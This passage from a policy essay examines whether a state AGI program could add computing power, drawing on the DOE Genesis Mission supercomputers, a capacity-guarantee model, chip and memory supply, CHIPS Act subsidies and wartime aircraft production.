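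Some people want a single project for safety and security. Western companies would have less reason to cut corners to beat one another, and thieves would have fewer security systems to attack. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of centralization, acknowledges that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

### What pooling takes away

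The most detailed treatment of this debate is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It agrees that combining compute would speed up American development, but argues that the speed-up is unlikely to last because a central project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also centralize its own efforts in response, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan.

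If pooling is worth about a year of progress, a merger that delays the leading companies' work by a year would cancel the gain. So would getting only a quarter as much progress out of each chip as the best company did. An efficiency loss that large seems unlikely, but a year's delay seems plausible when the government has to combine rival companies with different software, chips and managers, and decide who is in charge.

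Customers would lose service too. The estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations assumes that every accelerator in the pool is used for one run for 100 days, and many of those accelerators now answer users' requests. Forethought also worries that, in the longer term, a single project would lack the competition that pushes companies to sell better products to more people at lower prices, and could keep its best systems for itself. This adds to Forethought's main objection, that a single project would concentrate power. Without competing projects, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose abuse, and a small group could find it easier to seize permanent control.

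Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. It would reconsider if China turned out to lack the compute to respond, or if someone designed robust limits on the project's power. One design it suggests would limit the project to safety testing and pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The state would then need only the accelerators for the biggest runs, and companies could keep the ones that serve customers.

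The group also rejects the claim that rising costs will force a merger anyway. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the market and both recover their costs. Two projects would cost more than one, but competition might produce enough innovation to make up for the extra cost.

Pooling could reduce compute in later years. If companies feared that the government would take their next cluster, they would order fewer accelerators, and TSMC and the memory makers would have less reason to expand. The government could prevent this by paying owners in full or by placing the missing orders itself, but then pooling would no longer be cheap.

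Renting compute would frighten investors less than seizing it. At the late-November rate of $9.52 per chip per hour, renting a million B200s for 100 days would cost about $23 billion, half the assumed purchase price of the example order. But a request that large would push the rate up sharply.

Instead of pooling private compute, the state could build its own. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, calls for publicly owned AI infrastructure so that the government doesn't depend on a few contractors. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, replies that most of the money would go to duplicating what companies have already built, and that the government could not hire the necessary people at public salaries. He recommends partnerships with industry, citing the supercomputers that the Department of Energy already gets through contractors.

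### The Genesis Mission's shared machines

The Department of Energy has since gone further in that direction. For the supercomputers it announced in October 2025, the department provides the site, companies supply the machines and capital, and both use the computing power, according to an official quoted in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government would not design or build the biggest new machines, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*.

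Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first machine to open under the Genesis Mission. AMD is investing in it alongside the Energy Department. Public and private money for Lux and a later machine, Discovery, will total $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *AMD’s AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Lux, gives half of its 3.5 million yearly node-hours to Genesis (a node is a server with eight accelerators). The rest is for paying users and for AMD's development and testing. Outside partners must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period, equal to about 320 accelerators running around the clock.

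The public half equals only about 1,600 accelerators in constant use, and the projects AMD names include fusion plant design and river flow forecasts, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. If all of Lux worked on one model for 100 days at 40% of top speed, the rate Berg and Ho use, it would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the training compute of GPT-4, but only about a sixth of Grok 3's and about 1/1,700 of the compute in Berg and Ho's budget route. Lux's memory equals about 0.03% of 2026 HBM demand, too little to disturb the market.

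The other planned systems are larger or newer, and most are not yet running:

| System | Laboratory | Accelerators | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 4,000 AMD MI355X | opened November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | announced for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | no date in the announcement |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2027 |
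| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430 | delivery 2028, operation 2029 |

The Argonne rows come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), and the Los Alamos dates come from Bennet's *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026). The department had hoped to start Equinox in the first half of 2026, according to Marshall's *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (2025). In June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed Equinox and Solstice as in the planning stages.

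Solstice would be the largest computer in the department's laboratories, with 100,000 Blackwell accelerators, a tenth as many as in the example order. Blackwell's power draw falls between those of the H100 and Rubin, so Solstice's accelerators would need between 0.14 and 0.29 gigawatts. The private site in Abilene that Berg and Ho describe was planned for 3.4 gigawatts, more than ten times as much.

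Genesis has added little public money for hardware. According to Lockwood, its launch brought no new funding, and he believes that a $293 million call for research proposals in March 2026 drew on the budgets of other Energy Department offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The executive order behind Genesis told the energy secretary to identify computing resources that the government and its industry partners already had. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes a shared platform that consists mostly of laboratory facilities and commercial cloud services. Oracle also agreed to give the department immediate access to Hopper and Blackwell chips, which must have come from capacity Oracle already had or had ordered.

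Argonne wants even more private money for its next large machine. Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the laboratory asked companies how they might build a national Genesis supercomputing center with about 100,000 GPUs, the size of Solstice, and that Nvidia agreed to supply the chips. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that Argonne expects to need at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months and hopes to mostly avoid using taxpayers' money. The four biggest data center builders spend $6 billion in about three days. Investors would expect something in return, and Argonne has asked which organizations would like to reserve computing time or help pay for it.

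A state AGI program could copy the Lux arrangement on a larger scale. With half the hours on a machine with a million accelerators, it could use the whole machine for one 100-day run a year and have about 80 days left for experiments. Its partners would have the machine for the rest of the year, which would suit a company that wants to train its own models but not one that serves customers every day.

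## Public money for new fabs, power plants and grid equipment

Until new factories open, a government that orders accelerators takes most of them from other buyers. Supporters of a state program can still argue that it would add compute, because suppliers are now deciding how large the factories of 2028 and later will be, and public money could persuade them to build bigger.

### Why a state might pay for capacity that companies won't build

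A company has to choose the size of a fab years before it knows how many chips it will sell. It misses some sales if the fab is too small and pays for idle machines if the fab is too large, as memory makers often have. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) describes a cycle in which producers expand together when demand rises and prices collapse two or three years later, as they did after the 2018 boom and again in 2023.

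Spare capacity has benefits that its owner cannot charge for. Prices fall, small buyers get chips without paying a deposit, and a new customer can place an order without pushing anyone else out. A supplier considers only its own profit, so it builds less than would be best for itself and its customers combined. A government can also consider the benefits to customers.

A government can also commit for longer than private buyers. The longest memory contracts usually run for five years, while a fab can operate for decades. IFP similarly points out that a power plant takes longer to pay for itself than an AI data center lasts. A government could sign for ten or fifteen years, and it doesn't lose its financing when investors turn against AI. Suppliers fear that situation most, so the government's promise would be worth most to them then.

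IFP says the large computing firms can afford to invest heavily in energy, but uncertainty about technology, regulation and geopolitics holds them back. It thinks that when federal policy asks companies to take risks faster than they otherwise would, the government should carry part of the cost of uncertainty.

### How much a guarantee would add

A simple model of this choice, which economists call the newsvendor problem, shows what a guarantee could achieve. Let c be the yearly capital cost of one unit of capacity, including a normal return for investors. Let m be the margin on one unit sold, meaning its price minus the cost of running the line. The supplier pays c whether or not it sells the unit, and it earns m only if demand is high enough. It keeps adding capacity until the expected margin on one more unit just covers the capital cost:

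m × (chance that demand exceeds capacity) = c

So the supplier stops adding capacity when the chance that demand exceeds capacity equals c ÷ m. If that ratio is 0.4 and demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the supplier builds about 108 units, a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, and runs short 40% of the time.

Now the state promises to pay 25% of the margin on every unsold unit. If P is the chance that demand exceeds capacity, the supplier's condition becomes:

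P × m + (1 − P) × 0.25m = c

When c is 0.4m, P = (0.4 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.2. The supplier now builds about 125 units, enough that it runs short only 20% of the time.

In the table, the state's cost is its average yearly payment divided by the yearly capital cost of one unit of capacity. A figure of 18 means the state pays as much as the yearly capital cost of 18 units.

| Capital cost ÷ margin | What the state guarantees | Capacity built | Average sales | Average cost to the state |
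| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | nothing | 108 | 91 | 0 |
| 0.4 | all unsold units | 125 | 97 | 18 |
| 0.4 | only unsold units above 108 | 125 | 97 | 8 |
| 0.2 | nothing | 125 | 97 | 0 |
| 0.2 | all unsold units | 141 | 99 | 26 |

In the second row, the guarantee adds 18 units of capacity but only about 5 units of average sales, because the new lines often stand idle. If demand turns out to be 130, the state pays nothing and buyers get about 18 more units. If demand is 100, the original 108 units would have been enough, and the state pays for 25 idle units.

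The guarantee costs the state much less if it covers only the capacity that the supplier would not have built anyway. The supplier builds as much in the third row as in the second, but the average cost falls by more than half. However, only the supplier knows its original plan, so it can get larger payments by claiming that it would have built very little.

The last two rows describe a supplier with twice the margin. Without help, it builds as much as the less profitable supplier builds with the guarantee. Covering the same share of its capital cost would take a guarantee of only 12.5% of the margin. The supplier would then add another 16 units, but average sales would rise by only about 2. If the state kept the guarantee at 25% of the margin, the payment would exceed the capital cost, and the supplier could make money by building lines that nobody used.

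### Do suppliers still fear a collapse?

Chip and memory makers now earn margins far above those in the 0.4 example. SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*), and TSMC kept 58.7%.

The model's margin is somewhat larger than operating profit, which is calculated after subtracting depreciation. Suppose, for illustration, that SK hynix needs 20 won out of every 100 won of sales to pay for its plants, and that half of this is depreciation. Its margin is then 90 won, and the ratio of plant costs to margin is about 0.22. If it expected today's prices to last, it should have planned enough capacity to run short in only about two years out of nine. Yet customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply.

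One explanation is that SK hynix doesn't expect today's prices to last. If a new line earns a margin of 90 for three years and 33 for the next seven, the average is about 50 and the ratio is back to 0.4. A supplier that expects the boom to last three years can therefore be as cautious as the one in the model's first row, despite its higher margin now. BNP Paribas expects memory supply to come close to demand by mid-2027, a year earlier than it previously thought, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* (2026). A state guarantee that covered only unsold units would miss much of this risk, because producers usually still sell their chips in a memory glut, but at very low prices.

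SK hynix's plans fit this explanation. The company is bringing forward work on the shells of its new fabs, including those at Yongin and Cheongju, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand appears. The machines cost far more than the shells, so most of the spending stays optional. On its July earnings call, SK hynix said there was little danger of a glut because it expands based on confirmed orders, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. A ten-year state contract would be a confirmed order, so it could lead the company to install machines sooner.

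For the next two years, chip supply seems to be limited more by how long fabs take to build than by companies' fear of a glut. SK hynix has moved its Yongin schedule forward by 12 years, yet it warned in June that faster construction would not meet AI demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). TSMC is building about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five (SMM, *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*).

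TSMC isn't short of money either. In the third quarter it spent NT$443 billion on plants and equipment, less than half of the NT$920 billion its operations brought in, and it ended the quarter with about $126 billion in cash and securities, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of its October earnings call. A subsidy might change where TSMC builds, but the company could already afford to build more. It told investors that the supply of chipmaking machines was tight.

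TSMC also doesn't take customers' word for demand. It makes its own forecast and has sent teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centers. Even after allowing for power and customers' finances, it expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. If a government asked TSMC to expand, the company would presumably make the same checks and give more weight to a site with power than to an announced budget.

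### When extra output lowers the price of everything else

A large producer may also limit its output because producing more lowers the price of everything it sells. SK hynix has almost half of the HBM market, according to Nomura data in The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). Suppose its share is exactly half and the demand elasticity is 0.5. If SK hynix makes 2% more HBM, world supply rises by 1% and the price falls by 2%. Its revenue stays the same while its costs rise.

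A guarantee on unsold units doesn't help here, because SK hynix would sell every unit. It would hold back even if it were certain that demand would last.

SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than half of its operating profit in the first nine months. It may be limiting output to keep prices high, or it may have more cash than it can spend on cleanrooms. The evidence against deliberate restraint is stronger. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, and a producer that holds back while a rival grows loses customers. Long-term agreements also keep contract prices within a range, so extra output lowers the price on fewer sales and there is less reason to limit it. SK hynix says it will raise its capital spending significantly in 2027. There is no public evidence that the three memory makers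 are coordinating now, though Samsung and Hynix, as SK hynix was then called, both admitted to fixing DRAM prices in American cases in 2005.

Construction time is probably the main limit on chip production through 2027. After that, companies' caution about demand matters more, because they are deciding now how many cleanrooms to fill in 2029 and 2030. A government guarantee signed in 2027 could still change those decisions.

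### Private buyers already share the risk

Customers have begun to give suppliers much of the protection that a state would offer. By the end of July, Micron had signed 16 multi-year agreements, according to 박's comparison of the memory makers' contracts. Fourteen of them commit customers to buy at least $100 billion of memory, mostly by 2030. Customers have backed the agreements with $22 billion, including $18 billion in cash deposits, and must pay even if they don't take the chips, under "take-or-pay" terms. Samsung's five-year agreements also include advance payments, and a rolling clause adds a year to the term each year.

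These contracts have not yet been through a slump. Korea JoongAng Daily points out that if prices collapse, a customer may do better to pay the penalty and leave. The cash deposits on Micron's contracts equal about 18% of the minimum purchases, so a customer that risked only its deposit would gain by leaving once the market price was more than 18% below the contract price. Take-or-pay terms make leaving more expensive, but Micron would have to collect from customers that might be in financial trouble themselves. A government would be a more reliable debtor, which is an advantage of public money.

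Some chip buyers build the factory themselves. Tesla and SpaceX started building Terafab, a chip plant in Grimes County, Texas, in October. The first phase will cost $16.8 billion, and planning documents put the initial project at $55 billion and the total with later expansions at up to $119 billion, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Musk says his companies won't have the chips they need without the plant, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* (2026). The companies plan to use the chips in robots, self-driving taxis and data centers in space, so they bear the risk that demand falls short.

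Public money plays a small part in Terafab. Texas has promised SpaceX a $30 million grant. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) also reports a state tax break of $1.66 billion and a full exemption from county property tax, in return for $10 million up front and $20 million a year for 35 years. The state's support equals about a tenth of the first phase's cost, or 3% of $55 billion. Fabs in the United States can also claim a large federal tax credit.

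SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has already lost money on what was in effect a private contract to reserve capacity. By the end of September it had paid $9.48 billion toward power equipment for American AI data centers, but it then changed its plans and needed less. In November it reported a loss of $3.73 billion, including $2.85 billion in nonrefundable advances for manufacturing capacity and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). It may recover up to $2.1 billion over ten years through rebates on future purchases.

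### Who is paying for the gas plant in Ohio?

Part of that equipment was for SoftBank's site near Portsmouth, Ohio, where the plan is to build a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant on and around the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. The gas plant would have more than twice the capacity of the largest one operating in the United States and would cost an estimated $33 billion. It has both public and private financial backing.

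The public money comes from Japan. Under a trade framework that President Trump put into effect by executive order in September 2025, Japan promised up to $550 billion for American projects in return for a 15% tariff on most of its exports (POWER, 2026). The US government selects the projects. The agreement is not a treaty, so a later president could change it more easily.

In April, the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) signed an agreement to lend about $630 million for the plant, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). Commercial banks are lending another $1.26 billion, which Japan's state export credit agency insures. Together, the loans cover about 6% of the plant's estimated cost. More loans should follow as the work progresses, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S.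 Investment*.

The government expects to own the plant once it is built, according to Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US*. Japan and the United States would split the cash flow equally until Japan had recovered its investment with interest, and the United States would then take 90%.

Private companies have made the larger commitments so far. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease for the data center, and Nvidia has agreed to take over part of the lease in some circumstances, such as a default by the operator. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the SoftBank affiliate developing the site, and SB Energy and SoftBank plan to spend $4.2 billion on Ohio's grid, according to CNA's *Nvidia to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy*. GE Vernova has collected more than half the price of a contract for just under 8 gigawatts of equipment, according to MarketBeat, and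 expects to start shipping in volume in 2028 and 2029.

Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, reports that several analysts doubt the plant will work at this size and see more pitfalls than promise. Dennis Wamsted of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis told Mint that he doesn't expect the Japanese-backed plants to come anywhere near their announced size, if companies build them at all. The equipment payments make complete cancellation less likely.

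Even a finished plant would not prove that public finance increased the national power supply. The Ohio contract equals about a third of the turbine output that GE Vernova plans for 2028. Japan is also backing two gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania, and the developer, NextEra, will use part of its first $3.3 billion for down payments on equipment such as turbines. If turbine makers don't expand in response, cheap loans help these projects buy turbines that would have gone to other power plants. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, warns that government-directed projects could crowd out private ones.

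But the down payments also help turbine makers finance new production lines. GE Vernova is planning to expand, and the Ohio order is large enough to have influenced that decision. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 8 gigawatts it would have built for other customers without the order.

### What different kinds of public money add

An ordinary order for accelerators gives suppliers little reason to expand, because they can fill it by making other customers wait. A supplier can plan a building around a ten-year order with fixed yearly quantities, but the state then has to accept whatever it agreed to buy. Accelerators change every year or two, so a contract for a million Rubin GPUs in 2033 would commit the state to buying outdated chips.

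A capacity contract avoids this problem. The state pays a supplier to build a production line, or to keep one ready, and leaves open which chips the line will make. Governments used similar contracts for COVID-19 vaccines. The contract has to cover lines the supplier has not already planned, and set a deadline and a penalty for delay. It also has to specify who gets the output. If the supplier can sell all of it to others, the world's computing power can rise without the state program getting any of the increase. If the state takes all of it, the state program grows but other buyers get no extra supply.

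One capacity contract would rarely be enough, because the state would need both wafers and memory, and the fabs that make them depend on machines that are in short supply. The state might also have to pay the machine makers, and perhaps their suppliers. Money spent further up the supply chain can produce more new output, but it takes longer to do so.

Loans and loan guarantees help companies that can't borrow at a reasonable rate, which includes many developers of new kinds of power plants but not TSMC or SK hynix. IFP says advanced geothermal plants and small nuclear reactors have trouble attracting money because nobody knows what the first ones will cost or how long they will take. Public loans could add a lot there, but probably not before the 2030s. The projects planned under the Japanese framework include $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but Mint found little evidence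 of progress.

Supporting a second supplier is the best response when existing ones hold back on adding capacity. A newcomer has few sales to protect, so it has less to lose when prices fall. Intel is the obvious candidate in the United States, since it has its own fabs and is a partner in Terafab. Samsung is another, because its new plant in Texas could take orders from companies that now depend on TSMC. But changing suppliers is slow, because a chip designer has to redo much of its work for another company's process and the new fab will at first produce more defective chips. A second supplier also needs the same scarce machines as the existing ones.

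TSMC's response to Terafab suggests how competition might help. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company doesn't want to leave business to others, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, but only if it runs the fab. Musk insists that his companies will build and operate it, though he hasn't ruled out leasing part of it to TSMC.

The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, in return for $8.9 billion that it had mostly promised as grants. The new terms removed the construction milestones attached to those grants, so Intel got cash sooner, but the government gave up its main way of ensuring that the money produced new fabs.

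### How much the CHIPS Act added

Those grants came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided $39 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States and a tax credit for 25% of the cost of new plants. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. The law's effect depends on what companies would have built without it.

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate. It projected that the United States would attract 28% of the world's investment in chip plants from 2024 to 2032, compared with 9% without the CHIPS Act. On these figures, the law accounts for about two-thirds of the American investment. The association represents the companies that receive the money, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

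The estimate also covers only American fabs. If a company builds in Arizona instead of Taiwan, the American total rises and the world total stays the same. The cost is also higher, and TSMC expects its fabs abroad to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. Much of the subsidy therefore pays for a safer location. That may be worth the money if war threatens Taiwan, but it doesn't relieve a worldwide shortage of accelerators.

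It is hard to credit the law with every new plant, because companies announced some of them before Congress passed it. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and Samsung its Texas fab in November 2021, although companies already expected subsidies by the later date. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion without any new grant, while Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. Grants may therefore not have been decisive for the richest supplier, although the additional fabs still had public support through the tax credit.

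### OpenAI's requests and the compute reserve

In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI proposed extending the chip factory tax credit to AI data centers, AI server production and grid equipment. It also asked for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers. It argued that direct funding could shorten the wait for transformers and similar equipment from years to months.

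The tax credit for data centers would probably have added less computing power than the support for manufacturers. A credit makes data centers cheaper and raises demand for accelerators, but when chip factories are full, much of the money goes to higher chip prices. A grant to a transformer factory, by contrast, is aimed directly at a shortage.

In early November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could make it easier to finance AI chips. Within hours she said the word had muddied her point and OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major AI developers, and if one failed, others would take its place.

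Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip fabs. He thought it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, as long as they also kept the gains, and he supported a "strategic national reserve of computing power."

Critics saw this as another way to ask for help. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, argued that the company had promised to spend far more than it could earn and would look to taxpayers for the difference. At the time, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Government orders for computing power would reassure its lenders even if the government never guaranteed a loan. Altman's condition that the government should keep the gains partly addresses this objection,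 but it doesn't settle what price the government would pay or whether OpenAI would be one of the sellers.

A compute reserve also can't work like an oil reserve, because oil keeps for decades while accelerators lose value every year and their unused hours can't be recovered. At the late-November rental rate, leaving a million B200s idle would forgo nearly $7 billion a month. In about seven months, the lost rent would exceed the $45 billion assumed for the example order. If the government kept the machines busy instead, it would own an ordinary public cluster, with chips bought in the same market as everyone else's.

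Government purchasing makes more sense as a standing promise to buy accelerators when private demand falls. The government would buy few during a shortage and a set number at a set price in a slump. Suppliers could then build larger fabs knowing that the capacity would be used, much as they do with the guarantee in the capacity model. The government would get its compute cheaply and displace few other buyers.

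The promise works only if suppliers believe it, and they have reasons to doubt it. The government would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on accelerators just after an AI bust, when the purchase would look foolish to many voters. Congress normally appropriates money one year at a time. The change to Intel's terms also showed suppliers that a new administration can rewrite its predecessor's agreements. Putting the money in a separate account when the government signs the contract would make the promise more credible, but the government would have to provide the money during the boom.

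Transformers suit a reserve much better, because they last for decades and every utility needs them. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, proposed a "virtual reserve" of transformers, with the federal government as buyer of last resort. Manufacturers could then expand without worrying that demand would fall.

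## What earlier state purchases did to supply

Governments have placed large, urgent orders with strained industries before, and supply grew in each of the manufacturing cases here, sometimes by more than experts had thought possible. That record supports the view that a state AGI program would add computing power. But in most of these markets there were few private buyers, or suppliers could expand within about two years. Neither is true of accelerators at the end of 2026. Private companies buy nearly all of them, and a state that paid today for an additional wafer or memory plant would get little from it before 2028.

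| What the state paid for | Did supply grow? | Who went without? | How long did it take? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military aircraft, 1940–45 | about 3.5-fold after January 1942 | civilians, especially car buyers | about two years from Pearl Harbor to the peak |
| Enriched uranium, 1950s | yes, along with the power plants to make it | other users of power, steel and nickel | three to four years |
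| Integrated circuits, 1962–68 | from about 80,000 to 134 million a year | hardly anyone | prices fell by more than half in two years |
| Covid vaccines, 2020–21 | from nothing to about 11 billion doses | poorer countries and patients who needed other drugs | under two years |
| Research | economists disagree | private employers of scientists | as long as it takes to train scientists |

### Aircraft plants in the Second World War

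In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them, yet in 1944 alone it built about twice that many. Working hours and floor space in the aircraft plants grew about 2.5-fold after January 1942, while aircraft production grew 3.5-fold, so the plants produced roughly 35% more aircraft with the same labor and space.

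Earlier economists attributed such gains to experience, because the plants that had built the most aircraft were also the most productive. But the military preferred to buy from plants that were already productive, so their productivity may have led to the orders. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) avoids this problem by using shifts in demand that didn't depend on a plant's efficiency. Commanders decided whether they needed more bombers or more fighters for military reasons, such as the losses that bombers suffered when they flew without fighter escorts. Ilzetzki predicted each production line's output from what all the other plants were making of the same broad type, and used only the predicted part to measure demand.

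His data come from monthly reports to the Army Air Forces by 61 plants making 83 models. The reports gave the hours of work that went into the last aircraft delivered each month and the floor space in use. A line that received 1% more demand became about a third of a percent more productive within a year, compared with other lines. In plants that were already using their buildings and machines heavily, output per hour rose 60% more than in the other plants, and total factor productivity, which also counts capital, rose twice as much.

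To make more, the busiest plants replaced handwork with production lines and, in the six months after a jump in demand, moved an extra 10% of their working hours to outside workshops. Their managers also worked harder to keep staff from quitting or staying home. These figures come from the 2023 discussion paper, and the version Ilzetzki later published in the *American Economic Review* keeps its main conclusions.

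If accelerator factories responded in the same way, a state order that raised output by 10% would make them about 3% more productive within a year. In an industry making 10 million accelerators, that gain would supply about 330,000 of the million in the example order without any new buildings.

The aircraft plants had far more room to improve than chip fabs do now. Ilzetzki counts a plant as fully used if its busiest shift worked around the clock, seven days a week. By that measure, the median plant peaked at 52% at the end of 1942, compared with about 35% in normal times. A chip fab already runs day and night, and Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to push its N3 lines past their rated capacity this year. TSMC has also begun moving some steps to other fabs, much as the aircraft plants used outside workshops, so it is already using one of the easier ways to raise output.

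The online appendix to Ilzetzki (2024) discusses how far the study's results for aircraft plants apply to other times. The plants' gains are more impressive because their contracts gave them little reason to economize. The government usually repaid a plant's costs and added a fixed fee per aircraft, so most of the savings went to the government. But aircraft makers may have been about to adopt mass production anyway, and the government could dictate quantities because it was almost their only customer. Chipmakers adopted mass production long ago, and a state program would be one customer among several of similar size.

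The military bought nearly all the aircraft, so it displaced few private buyers. Other civilians gave up much more. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and converted their factories to war work.

### Did mobilization make industry less productive?

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the wartime aircraft numbers give a misleading picture of industry as a whole. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023), he estimates that it then fell 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or almost a fifth in all. Part of that loss was temporary, but productivity in 1948 was still about 9% below its 1941 level.

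According to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025), factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and from 1942 they suffered shortages, stop-and-go production and hoarding by other manufacturers. Most of what workers learned applied only to one product, which the country soon stopped making.

He illustrates the problem with two heavy bombers. Suppose a factory makes B-24s at a falling cost, stops to replace its machine tools, and then begins making B-29s at a much higher cost, which also falls. In almost any month, the factory is becoming more efficient. But whether it is more efficient at the end than at the beginning depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much and had a longer range, a bigger payload and a pressurized cabin. No civilian market existed to show what these improvements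 were worth, and wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat.

Field's own productivity figure also depends on how he counts capital. He estimates that the capital stock in manufacturing, including factories and tools the government owned, grew 6.75% a year between 1941 and 1948. Capital has a weight of 0.3 in his calculation, so because of its growth alone, output would have needed to grow about 2% a year to keep productivity from falling. Much of that equipment could make only weapons. Counting it as a full input makes productivity look worse, although taxpayers did pay for it and the country was left with idle machines.

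Field's and Ilzetzki's findings can both be right. Ilzetzki treats each new design as a separate product, so his method leaves out the efficiency a plant loses when it changes models. He also compares production lines in the same month, so a shortage that slowed all of them equally would not affect his estimate. His results are therefore good evidence that an order can get more out of a busy factory, while Field's are better evidence of what the whole economy lost while factories changed over and competed for the same materials.

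A state order for accelerators could produce versions of both effects. Nvidia changes designs every year or two, and each change brings new problems in stacking, packaging and testing. If a government also claimed priority for its order, other buyers might order early or ask for more than they need, as American manufacturers did with materials in 1942. But TSMC uses the same N3 process for many different chips, so what its engineers learn about reducing defects on a state program's processors would help them make later processors for other customers. Field's point about product-specific learning is therefore weaker for a fab than for a bomber plant.

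Production could expand much faster in the 1940s. Only about one in 12 of the aircraft the United States built during the war was complete by Pearl Harbor, but mobilization peaked 23 months later, according to Field. Ilzetzki finds a lag of about nine months between spending money on an aircraft plant and using the floor space. TSMC's second Arizona fab will need at least 15 months to reach volume production after its building is finished.

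### Uranium enrichment and the power plants built for it

After World War II, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that produced material for nuclear weapons, needed electricity on a scale few customers ever had. Its gaseous diffusion plants pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers to separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs. Each barrier separated only a little, so the pumps ran constantly.

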